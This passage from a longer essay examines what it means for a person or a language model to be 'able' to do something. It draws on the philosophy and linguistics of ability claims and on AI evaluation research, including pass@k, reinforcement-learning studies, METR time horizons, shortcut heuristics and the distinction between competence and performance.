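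### What a person can do with the model

The claim "A novice can do this with the model" attributes an ability to the novice. She can try and intend, so the theories of ability that were difficult to apply to a network apply to her without adjustment, with the model as part of her circumstances. In Vihvelin's terms, her ability is wide, because she would lose it if she lost access to the model.

Harding and Sharadin set such claims aside for separate treatment, but they point out that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that can't create it alone. Similarly, a language model can't mend a bicycle, but a person who has never mended one may be able to if the model explains each step. Or a model may be unable to write a long program that works at the first attempt, but a novice who runs the program and pastes each error message back into the conversation may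 get it working after thirty rounds. She is doing by hand what a scaffold could do automatically. So the fact that a novice can produce the program with the model's help doesn't imply that the model can produce it alone.

A model may also be able to do something that a user can't do with it. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of equation reliably, but only after one exact wording of the prompt, which the novice doesn't know. Like Lizzie with her hundred buttons, she can type the right prompt but doesn't know which one it is. Or suppose the model gives a correct proof once in twenty attempts. A mathematician can read all twenty and pick out the correct one, but the novice can't tell which to trust, so she isn't able to find a correct proof with the model, at least on request.

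Evaluators sometimes mix claims about a model's abilities with claims about what users get from it. In their HELM project, Liang and colleagues compared many language models using the same prompts for each, and defended this by treating prompts as user behaviour. Harding and Sharadin's objection to shared prompts is fair if the scores are meant to rank the models' abilities. If the scores are meant to show what people get from each model when they don't adapt their prompts to it, a shared prompt is reasonable, provided real users would write something like it.

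The two claims can also differ because of the scoring software. According to Harding and Sharadin, Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task after an update, but the drop came from a superficial formatting change that the automatic test couldn't handle. A programmer who removed the extra formatting would have noticed no such decline in what she could do with the model.

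Users may be able to do a task with a model even if the model contributes little. For example, 60% of novices might complete a task with the model when 55% would have completed it with a search engine. To find out how much the model adds, an evaluator has to compare people who have it with similar people who don't.

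## Does doing something once show that one can?

Kenny denied that a darts player who hits the bullseye by a fluke is able to hit it. This sounds less convincing once the dart is in the board. In *Does Success Entail Ability?*, Boylan imagines a terrible player making such a hit and argues that, since she hit the bullseye on that throw, she was able to hit it on that throw. Boylan thinks anyone who knows about the hit has to agree. Austin went further and held that a golfer's ability to hole a putt follows "merely from the premise" that he holes it. The claim is only about one occasion, so it makes sense to say that someone is a terrible player but was, admittedly, able to hit the board on that shot.

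A second reason to think that success implies ability is that "can't" seems to imply "won't". "I can't hit the bullseye on this shot, but I will" sounds absurd, and it sounds hardly any better with "might" instead of "will".

Before the throw, however, we are reluctant to grant the ability. Boylan's example is a player who never misses the board, but who often hits the bottom half when she aims for the top, and the top half when she aims for the bottom. Suppose that success always implies ability:

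1. On this throw, she will hit the top half or the bottom half.
2. If she will hit the top half, she can hit the top half.
3. If she will hit the bottom half, she can hit the bottom half.
4. So she can hit the top half, or she can hit the bottom half.

Boylan thinks the conclusion isn't true, because she has no control over which half she hits. The first premise is part of the story, so the problem must be in the other two premises.

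It is hard to give up these two premises and keep the rest of the evidence. In classical logic, "if she can't, she won't" is equivalent to "if she will, she can". And if hitting the bullseye shows that I was able to hit it a moment ago, it is unclear why being about to hit it doesn't show that I am able to now. On the possibility view, all these principles hold if the actual world always counts as relevant, and otherwise they all fail.

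### Before and after the throw

Boylan's solution relies on an example from Aristotle. Suppose a ruler will toss a coin tonight to decide whether to fight a sea battle tomorrow. "There will be a sea battle tomorrow" seems neither true nor false yet, because the future is still open. But if the battle takes place, we treat the prediction as true in retrospect, and can say, "I said there would be a sea battle, and indeed there would."

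Boylan treats ability claims the same way. "She will do A" is true if she does A in every possible world that shares the actual past up to now, false if she does A in none of them, and indeterminate otherwise. "S can do A" is true if S has an available action such that, if S does it, S will do A. It is false if every available action will lead to S's not doing A, and indeterminate otherwise. This is a version of the act conditional analysis, which Boylan helped to develop, that allows for an open future.

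Before the bad player throws, the worlds that share the actual past include some where she hits the bullseye and some where she misses, so "I can hit it" is indeterminate. After a lucky hit, all the worlds that share the past include the hit, so it is settled that the action she took led to the bullseye, and "I was able to hit it" is true. Boylan can also explain why "I can't, but I will" sounds absurd. "I can't" is true only if every available action leads to a miss, and she must take one of them, so she will miss.

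This explains our judgements well, but it depends on the future being open. If the state of her muscles and the air already determines where the dart will land, then "I can hit it" is already true or false, and our reluctance must come from not knowing which. Boylan could reply that the worlds need to share only the relevant facts about the past, but then we need to know why facts about her muscles aren't relevant.

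### "A pu soulever" and "pouvait soulever"

A different worry is that "was able to" may not ascribe an ability at all. Nadathur (2022), in *Causation and the logic of ability*, quotes Irving Thalberg's remark that "'was able' sometimes means 'had the ability', and sometimes means 'did.'" French uses different verb forms for the two:

- *Luc a pu soulever la valise* (perfective)
- *Luc pouvait soulever la valise* (imperfective)

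The French sentences *Luc a pu soulever la valise* and *Luc pouvait soulever la valise* both translate as "Luc was able to lift the suitcase." Only the second can be followed by "but he didn't lift it, because he was afraid of hurting his back", since *a pu* implies that he lifted it. Linguists call this implication an actuality entailment.

The two forms differ in aspect, which is how an event relates to the period we are talking about. In "Matt walked to the store last night", the perfective means that the whole walk happened last night. In "Matt was walking to the store", the imperfective means that the walk was under way at the time we are talking about. English doesn't mark this difference on "was able to", so the phrase is ambiguous.

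Santorio suggests that grammatical aspect may be distorting Boylan's evidence. If "I was able to hit the bullseye" just means "I hit the bullseye", then it follows from the hit, but the inference shows nothing about ability. However, Boylan's inference runs from "did" to "was able to", the reverse of an actuality entailment. An actuality entailment explains Boylan's inference only if the perfective form of "was able to" means no more than "did", and linguists disagree about what that form means.

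Rajesh Bhatt proposed in 1999 that "able" means roughly "manage", so "Luc was able to lift the suitcase" means that he managed to lift it. In his account, the imperfective adds a hidden "generally", and "Luc generally manages to lift it in normal conditions" may be true even if he has never lifted it. Nadathur objects that *réussir*, the ordinary French verb for "manage" or "succeed", doesn't behave this way, since *Jean réussissait à parler à Marie* is imperfective but still implies that Jean spoke to Marie. Bhatt also has to treat the "can" of ability as a different word from the "can" of possibility.

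In Valentine Hacquard's 2006 account, "can" is still a possibility operator. The perfective applies outside it and reports an actual past event, while "can" adds that in some possible world this event is one of Luc lifting the suitcase. Hacquard assumes that an event which is a lifting in one world is a lifting in every world where it occurs, so Luc actually lifted the suitcase. When *pouvoir* expresses what may be true for all we know, it applies outside the perfective. This explains why *Jean a bien pu partir* ("Jean may well have left") doesn't imply that he left.

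Nadathur's main objection to Hacquard's account is that it erases the difference between possibility and necessity. *Jane a pu prendre le train pour aller à Paris* means that Jane was able to take the train to Paris. With *a dû* in place of *a pu*, it means that she had to. On Hacquard's account, the two sentences should both mean that she took the train. But if she could also have driven, only the first is acceptable.

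On Nadathur's account, Luc is able to lift the suitcase if some action is available to him that is causally necessary and sufficient for his lifting it. Having such an action available is a state, but the perfective normally describes events. When French speakers put a state of this kind in the perfective, they report an event that displayed it, so *Juno a été rapide* ("Juno was fast") means that Juno did something quickly. Similarly, *Luc a pu soulever la valise* ("Luc was able to lift the suitcase") means that Luc took the action and, because it was sufficient, lifted the suitcase.

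This account also applies to luck. In an example from Thalberg, Brown fires 600 shots without coming close to the target, then hits three bullseyes in a row, and then shoots as wildly as before. It sounds right to say that Brown was able to hit three bullseyes in a row, but not that he is able to. Nadathur explains that the hits show the right action was available to him at the time, while nothing shows it will be available again. But it is unclear what this action was. Pulling the trigger wasn't enough for a hit. Firing at exactly the right angle was, but it is odd to call this available to a man who couldn't have fired at that angle on purpose.

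Boylan and Schultheis, in *Actuality Entailments and the Conditional Analysis*, start from the observation that the perfective form presupposes an attempt. *Luc n'a pas pu soulever la valise* ("Luc wasn't able to lift the suitcase") suggests that he tried and failed, and the question *Est-ce que Luc a pu soulever la valise ?* also suggests that he tried. With the simple conditional analysis, the actuality entailment follows:

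1. Luc tried to lift the suitcase. (This is what the perfective presupposes.)
2. If he tried to lift it, he lifted it. (This is what "able" means.)
3. So he lifted it.

They derive the presupposition from a more general one, that the perfective applies only to matters already settled by the end of the period in question. Whether Matt walked to the store last night is always settled by the end of the night. But if Luc never tried to lift the suitcase, it is normally not settled whether he would have succeeded. A listener therefore assumes he tried.

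One exception may be a problem. If the suitcase weighed a tonne, Luc's failure would be settled in advance, so he could have been unable to lift it, in the perfective sense, without trying. Yet Boylan and Schultheis report that it is unacceptable to say, with the perfective, that Luc knew just by looking that he wasn't able to lift it and so didn't try, even though that sounds like a case where failure was certain.

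An account based only on the meaning of "able" seems unlikely to explain every actuality entailment. Lahiri's *Modal-Aspect interactions in Bangla* reports that Hacquard showed these entailments also arise with necessity modals, including ones unrelated to ability. Nadathur adds that *L'ascenseur a pu soulever 300 livres* implies that the lift did lift 300 pounds, although a lift doesn't act or try. But Boylan's evidence still holds on both of the last two accounts, because on them *a pu* ascribes an ability and adds that the subject acted or tried. Only Bhatt's account makes the inference from "I hit it" to "I was able to hit it" close to "I hit it, so I managed to."

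### Two defences of the possibility view

Willer argues in *Two Puzzles about Ability Can* that "can" always expresses possibility, but that the "can" of ability is about possible actions instead of possible states of affairs. On this view, as on Brown's, Mary can hit the board if one of her available actions guarantees that she hits it, even if none guarantees that she hits the top half.

On Brown's account, "Mary can't hit the bullseye" is true whenever she isn't guaranteed to hit it. Willer improves on this by counting the sentence as true only if every available action rules out a hit, so "can't" implies "won't". If she might get lucky, neither the sentence nor its negation holds.

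Willer's evidence that "can" has a single meaning comes from sentences with "or". "We can speak Dutch or French with each other" normally implies that we can speak Dutch and that we can speak French. "You may have tea or coffee" likewise implies that you may have either. If the "can" of ability were really a conditional, these similar inferences would need separate explanations.

On Willer's account, an action is available only if the agent understands well enough how to achieve the result. A lucky success doesn't come from such understanding, so it doesn't show ability. But Willer doesn't explain what this understanding consists of, and Boylan objects that the account doesn't predict that past success implies past ability.

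Santorio also treats "can" as expressing possibility, but he adds the condition that some state of the subject must be causally sufficient for the outcome. He treats this condition as a presupposition, like the one carried by "know". "Ben knows that Clem won" and "Ben doesn't know that Clem won" both imply that Clem won, so neither seems right to say if Clem lost. Similarly, if Ava is a beginner who might get lucky, "Ava is able to hit the target" and "Ava isn't able to hit the target" both sound wrong.

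Santorio, in *Ability as Dependence Modality*, adds skill and chance to his causal model of a dart throw:

good throw = min(intention, max(skill, chance))

If Ava intends to throw and her skill is 1, she throws well whatever the value of chance. If her skill is 0, she throws well only if chance is 1. So when a beginner hits the target by luck, nothing about her was sufficient for the hit, and "She is able to hit the target on this throw" is undefined. This is so even if we know in advance that she will hit it.

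Santorio gives three arguments for leaving agency out:

- **A magic dart.** Ben is a mediocre player, but a magician will steer his dart to the target however he throws it. If he throws, he will hit the target, so theories based on available actions imply that he is able to hit it. Santorio finds a clear sense in which he isn't, because the hit doesn't depend on him.
- **A baby in a safe carrier.** "The baby cannot fall" is true, but "The baby is not able to fall" sounds odd. If it meant that the baby won't fall whatever she does, it should be fine.
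- **Things that aren't actions.** People are able to fall asleep quickly or fight off a virus, and an algorithm is able to approximate the solutions of an equation.

Santorio also strengthened the extra condition because of the baby example. The earlier version required a sufficient state only in worlds where the baby falls. If there are no such worlds, the condition holds trivially and "The baby is not able to fall" is true. In the later version, facts about the baby must settle whether she falls, and they don't, because the carrier settles it.

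The third argument is the strongest, although Mandelkern would treat some of these sentences as circumstantial. The first is less secure, since "Ben is able to hit the target, thanks to the magician" doesn't sound clearly false. The theory also leaves a great deal to context. Santorio notes that "Ava is able to win the lottery" sounds odd, but becomes acceptable if only people whose names begin with A may win. He explains this by adding the drawing of Ava's ticket to the background conditions. But then we need a reason not to count a lucky throw as background too.

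### What is the chance that she can?

Mandelkern offers a new kind of evidence against both defences. Suppose Susie hits the bullseye once in a thousand throws, purely by luck, and will throw at 3 p.m. Most people would say there is a 0.1% chance that she will be able to hit the bullseye then. If ability required control, the chance should be zero, because we know she has none.

Treating control as a presupposition doesn't make the answer any easier to explain. If we know that Liam has never missed a rent payment, it seems misguided to ask for the chance that he will miss another one, but the question about Susie doesn't seem misguided. If we ignore the presupposition, all that remains of Santorio's analysis is that Susie hits the bullseye in some relevant world. We are certain of that, so the answer should be 100%.

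To test whether people are really giving the chance that Susie *will* hit the bullseye, Mandelkern supposes that there is only a 50% chance that she will throw. The chance that she will hit the bullseye then falls to 0.05%, but the chance that she can hit it still seems to be 0.1%, the chance that she would succeed if she tried. Mandelkern concludes that success implies specific ability and that some form of conditional analysis is correct. In Kenny's card case, he thinks there is a 50% chance that the player can draw a red card, although he reports that some people have no clear judgement about such cases.

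Chance judgements also raise a problem for the act conditional analysis. Mandelkern (2024), in *Ability vs. control*, describes a case in which Ann has two shuffled packs and may draw one card from either. When asked for the chance that she can draw a club, people may answer 1/4, or 1 if they count each card as a separate option. But if her available actions are drawing from the first pack and drawing from the second, the analysis implies that the chance is 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16, an answer nobody seems to give. Mandelkern replies that people also avoid this answer when asked for the chance that there is a pack from which Ann will draw a club if she tries it. The problem may therefore be with how we judge the chances of such conditionals.

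Schwarz's stronger sense of ability requires control, but Mandelkern doubts that control is part of the meaning of "able". We may need to know that someone has control before we can confidently say that she is able to do something, and she may have to succeed regularly to count as generally able to do it. Those connections could explain why control seems essential, even if "able" has no separate sense that requires it. The same seminar notes raise the question, when discussing lifts and black holes, of whether there is "any truly agential modality at all".

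The evidence about chances seems stronger than the intuition about control. The intuition is only that we shouldn't say beforehand that Susie can hit the bullseye, and a 0.1% chance of being right is reason enough not to say it. Boylan's account can also explain the evidence about chances if an indeterminate claim can have a chance between 0 and 1, as "The coin will land heads" apparently does.

### "Was able to solve it" and "can solve it"

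Suppose a language model makes twenty attempts at a mathematics problem and solves it only on the fourteenth. The natural readings of some reports about it are:

| Report | Natural reading | Is it correct? |
|---|---|---|
| "On attempt 14, the model was able to solve it" | It solved the problem on that attempt (*a pu*) | Yes |
| "On attempt 13, the model was not able to solve it" | It tried and failed | Yes, if it tried |
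| "The model can solve it on the next attempt" | It has a specific ability | The accounts disagree |
| "The model can solve it" | It has a general ability | One success doesn't establish this |

The first report is true even if the model solved the problem by luck. It is also true that the model was able to solve the problem during the test, since the successful attempt happened then. The second report may mislead because "was not able to" suggests that the model tried and failed on attempt 13, when it may have refused to answer or the software may have cut it off.

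If the model has a 5% chance of success, Mandelkern's view implies a 5% chance that it can solve the problem on the next attempt. On Boylan's view, the claim that it can is indeterminate as long as the random draws are still open. But software usually produces its "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting number, called a seed. Once the seed and everything else about the run are fixed, the result may be settled even if nobody knows it, in which case the claim is already true or false. On Santorio's view, the claim is undefined if the outcome depends on draws that don't belong to the model. On Willer's view, it depends on whether the model understands enough about how to solve the problem, which one correct answer may not reveal.

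The most likely mistake is to go from "The model was able to solve it" to "The model can solve it". The first is about a past attempt, while the second suggests that the model would solve it again under normal conditions. Brown's three bullseyes show that the second doesn't follow from the first. The opposite mistake is to conclude from nineteen failures that the model can't solve the problem. If "can't" implies "won't", saying this about the next attempt rules out a success that has a 5% chance of happening.

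The noun "capability" behaves differently from "able". Nadathur points out that *Jean a eu la capacité de soulever un frigo, mais il ne l'a pas soulevé* ("Jean had the capacity to lift a fridge, but he didn't lift it") is acceptable, even though the verb is perfective. English seems to work the same way. "The model had the capability to solve the problem" doesn't imply that the model solved it. "The model managed to solve the problem" does imply that, but it implies nothing about the next attempt.

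## How reliable success must be, and for what reasons

A program that ignores its prompt and picks every token at random has some chance of writing any answer that fits within its maximum output. But even if it once happened to write a correct proof, it would be absurd to say it can prove theorems, and it seems to lack almost every other ability too.

A system that solves a problem once in twenty attempts is far more reliable than this program, but it fails 95% of the time. In theories with a reliability threshold, such as Jaster's, the threshold depends on context. To choose a threshold, we need to know whether our purposes require only one success or success on every attempt.

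### At least once, or every time

Let p be the chance of success on one attempt and k the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent and p is the same for each, then:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of success every time = p^k

The first formula holds because the system fails a single attempt with probability 1 − p, and so fails k attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. AI researchers call the probability of at least one success in k attempts pass@k.

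| p | At least once in 10 | At least once in 50 | Every time in 10 | Every time in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40% | 92% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | almost 100% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 90% | 61% |

A system that solves a problem once in twenty attempts, on average, will probably solve it within 50. A system with a 90% success rate, which most people would call able to do the task, has only about a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. To have a 95% chance, it would need a success rate of about 99.5%. A mathematician who wants one proof could therefore use a system that would be useless for paying a company's invoices.

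It is reasonable to assume that attempts are independent when a model answers the same prompt repeatedly with fresh random draws. The assumption fails at temperature zero, where every attempt gives practically the same answer. It also fails if the model's context includes its earlier attempts, because the model may then correct its mistakes or repeat them.

Even when the attempts are independent, p has to be the success rate on a single problem, not the average over a benchmark. Suppose two models both score 50%. One has a 50% chance of solving each problem, so it will solve nearly all of them at least once in ten attempts. The other always solves the same half of the problems and never the rest, so more attempts don't help it.

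A high chance of at least one success is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt succeeded. An automatic checker solves this problem, but it must be very accurate if successes are rare. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. In 1,000 attempts, our system produces about 50 correct answers and 950 wrong ones. The checker accepts all 50 correct answers and about 48 wrong ones, so only about half of the accepted answers are correct. If it accepted just 0.1% of the wrong answers, about 98% of the accepted ones would be correct. Failed attempts must also use few resources and do no harm. Repeated attempts are not acceptable, for example, if each failure deletes the wrong files.

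Guessing can also make pass@k meaningless. A program that picks one of four options at random has a 94% chance of choosing the correct one at least once in ten attempts.

### Does training add abilities or make them reliable?

Researchers have used pass@k to study a common way of training models, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a program checks them, for example by comparing them with the known solution or by running the model's code. Training then adjusts the model to make correct answers more likely. Models usually score much better afterwards, but they may only have become more reliable at what they could already do.

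Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared how models did on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models they were trained from overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

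For example, suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems, while the trained model has a 90% chance on 60 of them and no chance on the other 40. With one attempt at each problem, the base model solves about 5 and the trained model about 54. With 128 attempts at each, the base model solves nearly all 100 and the trained model solves 60.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning abilities come from the base models and are limited by them. To rule out lucky guesses, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model got right less than 5% of the time. On one benchmark, each model had 25 such problems. The base model gave at least one sound argument for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23. They acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even uniformly random text would include a correct solution, so the comparison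 is informative only when the number of attempts is feasible.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that a fall in pass@k doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new. Training often uses eight attempts per problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is already almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't raise that chance, but it makes the model's answers less varied, which can make it fail on other problems it could have solved. In one experiment with twenty passes through the training problems, the model's success rate with one attempt rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth pass and the last, while its rate with 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

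When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its success rate with 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This is good evidence that the training can extend what a model solves within a realistic number of attempts. They also found that ordinary training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times, although it made more problems unsolvable. The base model may have been able to solve those newly solvable problems too, but very rarely, since a model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

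In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared twenty trained models with the models they had started from, and traced most of the improvement to two sources. The trained models more often finished their answers in time when the token limit was tight, and were more often right when it was generous. Problems that only the trained model solved, minus those that only the original solved, added at most 2.1 percentage points to the score. Yang counted a problem as unsolved after just eight wrong answers. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved by this measure, only 3.5% were still solved only by the trained model after more attempts and a reading of the answers.

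*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the dispute as unresolved and gives an example of how much training can reduce the variety of a model's answers. A base model began 16 answers to a competition problem in 15.6 different ways on average, while the trained version used only 3.2. According to *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), the training improves behaviour by changing which outputs are likely, without changing how the model internally represents arithmetic errors. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) tries to reconcile the two sides. Training on hard problems can extend what a model solves, but the model also forgets how to solve some easy ones, which can hide the gain.

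The evidence so far suggests that this training mostly makes models more reliable and occasionally adds something new. Yang's largest model and the model in the Minerva comparison both had 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger models with longer training.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. If being able to solve a problem requires a high rate of success, then training that raises the rate from 5% to 90% gives the model an ability it lacked, even if the base model could already write the same solutions. If one possible success is enough, the training makes the model more reliable but adds no new ability.

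Researchers differ widely on how often a system must succeed at a problem to count as able to solve it. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) restart a model from various points in a failed attempt and estimate its chance of reaching the correct answer from each. If the chance is never above 10%, they class the problem as beyond the model's capability. By that standard, a problem that a system solves once in twenty attempts may be beyond it, whereas Yue and colleagues would count it as solvable.

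### Half the time, most of the time, or up to standard

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, states its threshold openly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) explains that a model's 50% time horizon is the time people need for software tasks that the model solves with 50% probability. The 80% time horizon is the same measure with a stricter threshold. For OpenAI's GPT-5, METR's figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Lowering the threshold from 80% to 50% therefore makes the same model look more than five times as capable.

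Some of this difference may arise because longer tasks have more steps that can go wrong. Suppose a task is a chain of k equally long steps, and each step independently succeeds with probability p. The chance of completing the task is then p^k. Under this model, if GPT-5 completes half of the tasks that take 2 hours 17 minutes, it should complete 80% of those that take about 44 minutes. The reported figure of 25 minutes is lower, which suggests that some short tasks are hard for reasons other than their length.

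Fithian's reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems supports this. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly more difficult for AI systems. A model's success rate therefore changes little over that range, so a small change in the success threshold can change the time horizon a lot. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is also a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

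Newer models have much longer time horizons. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model solves most of METR's tasks and few of the tasks are very long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

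A time horizon also depends on the kind of task. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% time horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements with figures OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real work being far messier than a benchmark.

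Another way to set the threshold is to ask whether the work is good enough to use. Suppose a company asks a model for reports with ten essential parts, and each part has an independent 82% chance of being right. On average, 82% of the parts in a report are right, but only about 14% of reports are right in every part. So if a job requires every part to be acceptable, an average grade isn't enough to show whether a model can do it.

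### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model that has memorised the answers to a test gets every question right every time, but it may be unable to answer a single new question. To judge whether a model can do something, we therefore need to know why it succeeds as well as how reliably.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy and colleagues (2019) studied BERT, an early language model that did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from simple rules of thumb, such as accepting a conclusion if its words all appear in the premise. This rule correctly accepts that "The judge smiled" follows from "The judge and the lawyer smiled", but it also wrongly accepts that "The lawyer thanked the judge" follows from "The judge thanked the lawyer". McCoy and colleagues wrote examples on which such rules give wrong answers, and BERT did much worse on them.

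Memorised test questions were also a problem for early models. Kıcıman and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, reports that GPT-4 got 65% of the physics questions right on the public part of a science benchmark, but only 26% on newly generated ones. Some of this drop could be because the new questions were harder. Fodor also points out that new questions don't remove the problem completely, because a model may have learned the typical form of the questions.

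Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, test whether a model still answers correctly when a problem is reworded. Each problem describes a line of people in sentences such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and asks whether one person is in front of another. A second version describes the same line but puts the sentences in a different order and rephrases some of them, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy". The model gets full credit only if it answers both versions correctly. This resembles the part of CAMA's behavioural test that makes irrelevant changes to the input, except that Jiang and Zhai also require the answers to be right.

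With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original versions correctly. The results for the pairs were:

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both versions right | 56.8% |
| Exactly one version right | 32.7% |
| Both versions wrong | 10.5% |

GPT-4.1's average accuracy over both versions was 73.1%. If its answers to the two versions had been independent, it would have got both right about 53% of the time, not much below the actual 56.8%. So getting one version right was only weak evidence that it would get the other right. Because the questions have yes-or-no answers, random guessing would score 50% on single questions and 25% on pairs.

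A model's overall accuracy can hide this instability. GPT-5-mini scored 70% on the original versions and 72% on the reworded ones over all the lengths tested, even though it got only one version right in about a third of the pairs. The two scores were close because it failed only the reworded version almost as often as it failed only the original.

These results are for models that answered with little or no step-by-step reasoning. Setting GPT-5.4's reasoning to high effort removed nearly all the dependence on wording for lines of up to 1,024 people, and it got over 99% of both versions right. In a separate test with 2,048 people, it got 94% of the original versions right but only 65% of the reworded ones. Jiang and Zhai also changed how they presented the problems in that test, so the longer line may not be the only cause of the gap.

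### Shortcuts that always work

Jiang and Zhai acknowledge that their task has a shortcut, because the question is always about the two people at the ends of the line. If Amy is one of them and any sentence implies that she is in front of somebody, she must be at the front, since the person at the back isn't in front of anyone. A model could therefore answer from one sentence and ignore the other 1,022.

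A model that always used this shortcut correctly would get every pair right, and not by luck. It would be able to say which end of a line a person is at, but it might still be unable to compare two people in the middle, where the shortcut doesn't work. To find out, we would have to ask about them. The shortcut is therefore enough for the narrower ability, but it could make the model appear to have the broader one when it doesn't.

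The same applies to memorisation. A program with a complete table of two-digit sums has the narrower ability to add two-digit numbers. A physics student can't rely on stored answers this way, because there is no complete list of physics problems.

A heuristic can amount to a real ability even if the person using it doesn't understand the task. Many people multiply long numbers by a method they can't explain, and we still say they can multiply, because the method works for all the numbers they might need to multiply. BERT's rules of thumb didn't amount to an ability, because they failed on ordinary sentences that happened to be rare in the tests.

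In the hardest cases, a heuristic always works at present but might stop working. Suppose Kevin tells Ming vases from forgeries by how worn they are. If this worked for every possible vase, he would be able to detect forgeries by judging wear, and CAMA would give the same result. Now suppose it works for every existing vase, but only because no forger has yet made a forgery that looks new. Kevin's success rate is 100%, and a museum that wants him to sort a collection it already owns can say that he is able to detect forgeries. An auction house that expects new forgeries can't say this, because it has to consider vases that a better forger might make next year.

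## Competence that does not show in performance

Kevin's perfect record could make him look more able than he is. A poor record can also mislead, because someone may be able to do a thing and still fail every time we observe them.

The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the standard terms for this in 1965. A speaker's competence is her knowledge of her language, and her performance is what she says and understands on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday". She knows the past tense of "swim", so the slip doesn't count against her competence. By contrast, someone who can't follow a Mandarin sentence because she has never learned the language lacks the knowledge. Competence in this sense is close to general ability, and tiredness or a limited memory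 can mask it.

Psychologists use the distinction between competence and performance to compare minds that work under different limits. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but when they watch a puppet show, they stare longer at objects that float without support. They know something about gravity, but their clumsiness hides it. Removing an obstacle like this can also confirm that the competence is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar.

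Firestone wants "species-fair" comparisons for machines too. For example, an image-recognition program may have to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people can describe a picture however they like. A fair test would give both the same limits or adapt the task to each.

### Why a model may fail at what it can do

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, a definition that does not mention knowledge. They complain that researchers who study language models use the distinction between competence and performance almost entirely to explain away successes. They describe three kinds of obstacle that can make a competent model fail.

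A test can hide an ability by making an extra demand unrelated to it. In 2024, Hu and Frank used two methods to test whether language models were sensitive to grammar. In the first, they asked a model which was the better sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". In the second, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences, without asking it anything. Models of different sizes often did better with the second method. A model could therefore choose the wrong sentence when asked and still assign a higher probability to the correct one.

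An unfair comparison can also hide competence. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback that the models had not. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on.

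The second obstacle is a limit on computation. A model that must answer immediately can't solve many problems that take several steps, but it often can if it writes out the steps first. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can repeat its internal calculations before it answers, without writing anything. They gave it a sentence about someone putting glow sticks in jars who had to get larger jars because the (blank) were too big. With the same network and the same sentence, the model rated "jars" as more likely than "glow sticks" after a few repetitions, and "glow sticks" as more likely after more.

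Third, one mechanism can interfere with another. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network memorised the sums it saw in training and also developed a general method for solving new ones, but the memorised answers still made it get many new sums wrong until later training removed them.

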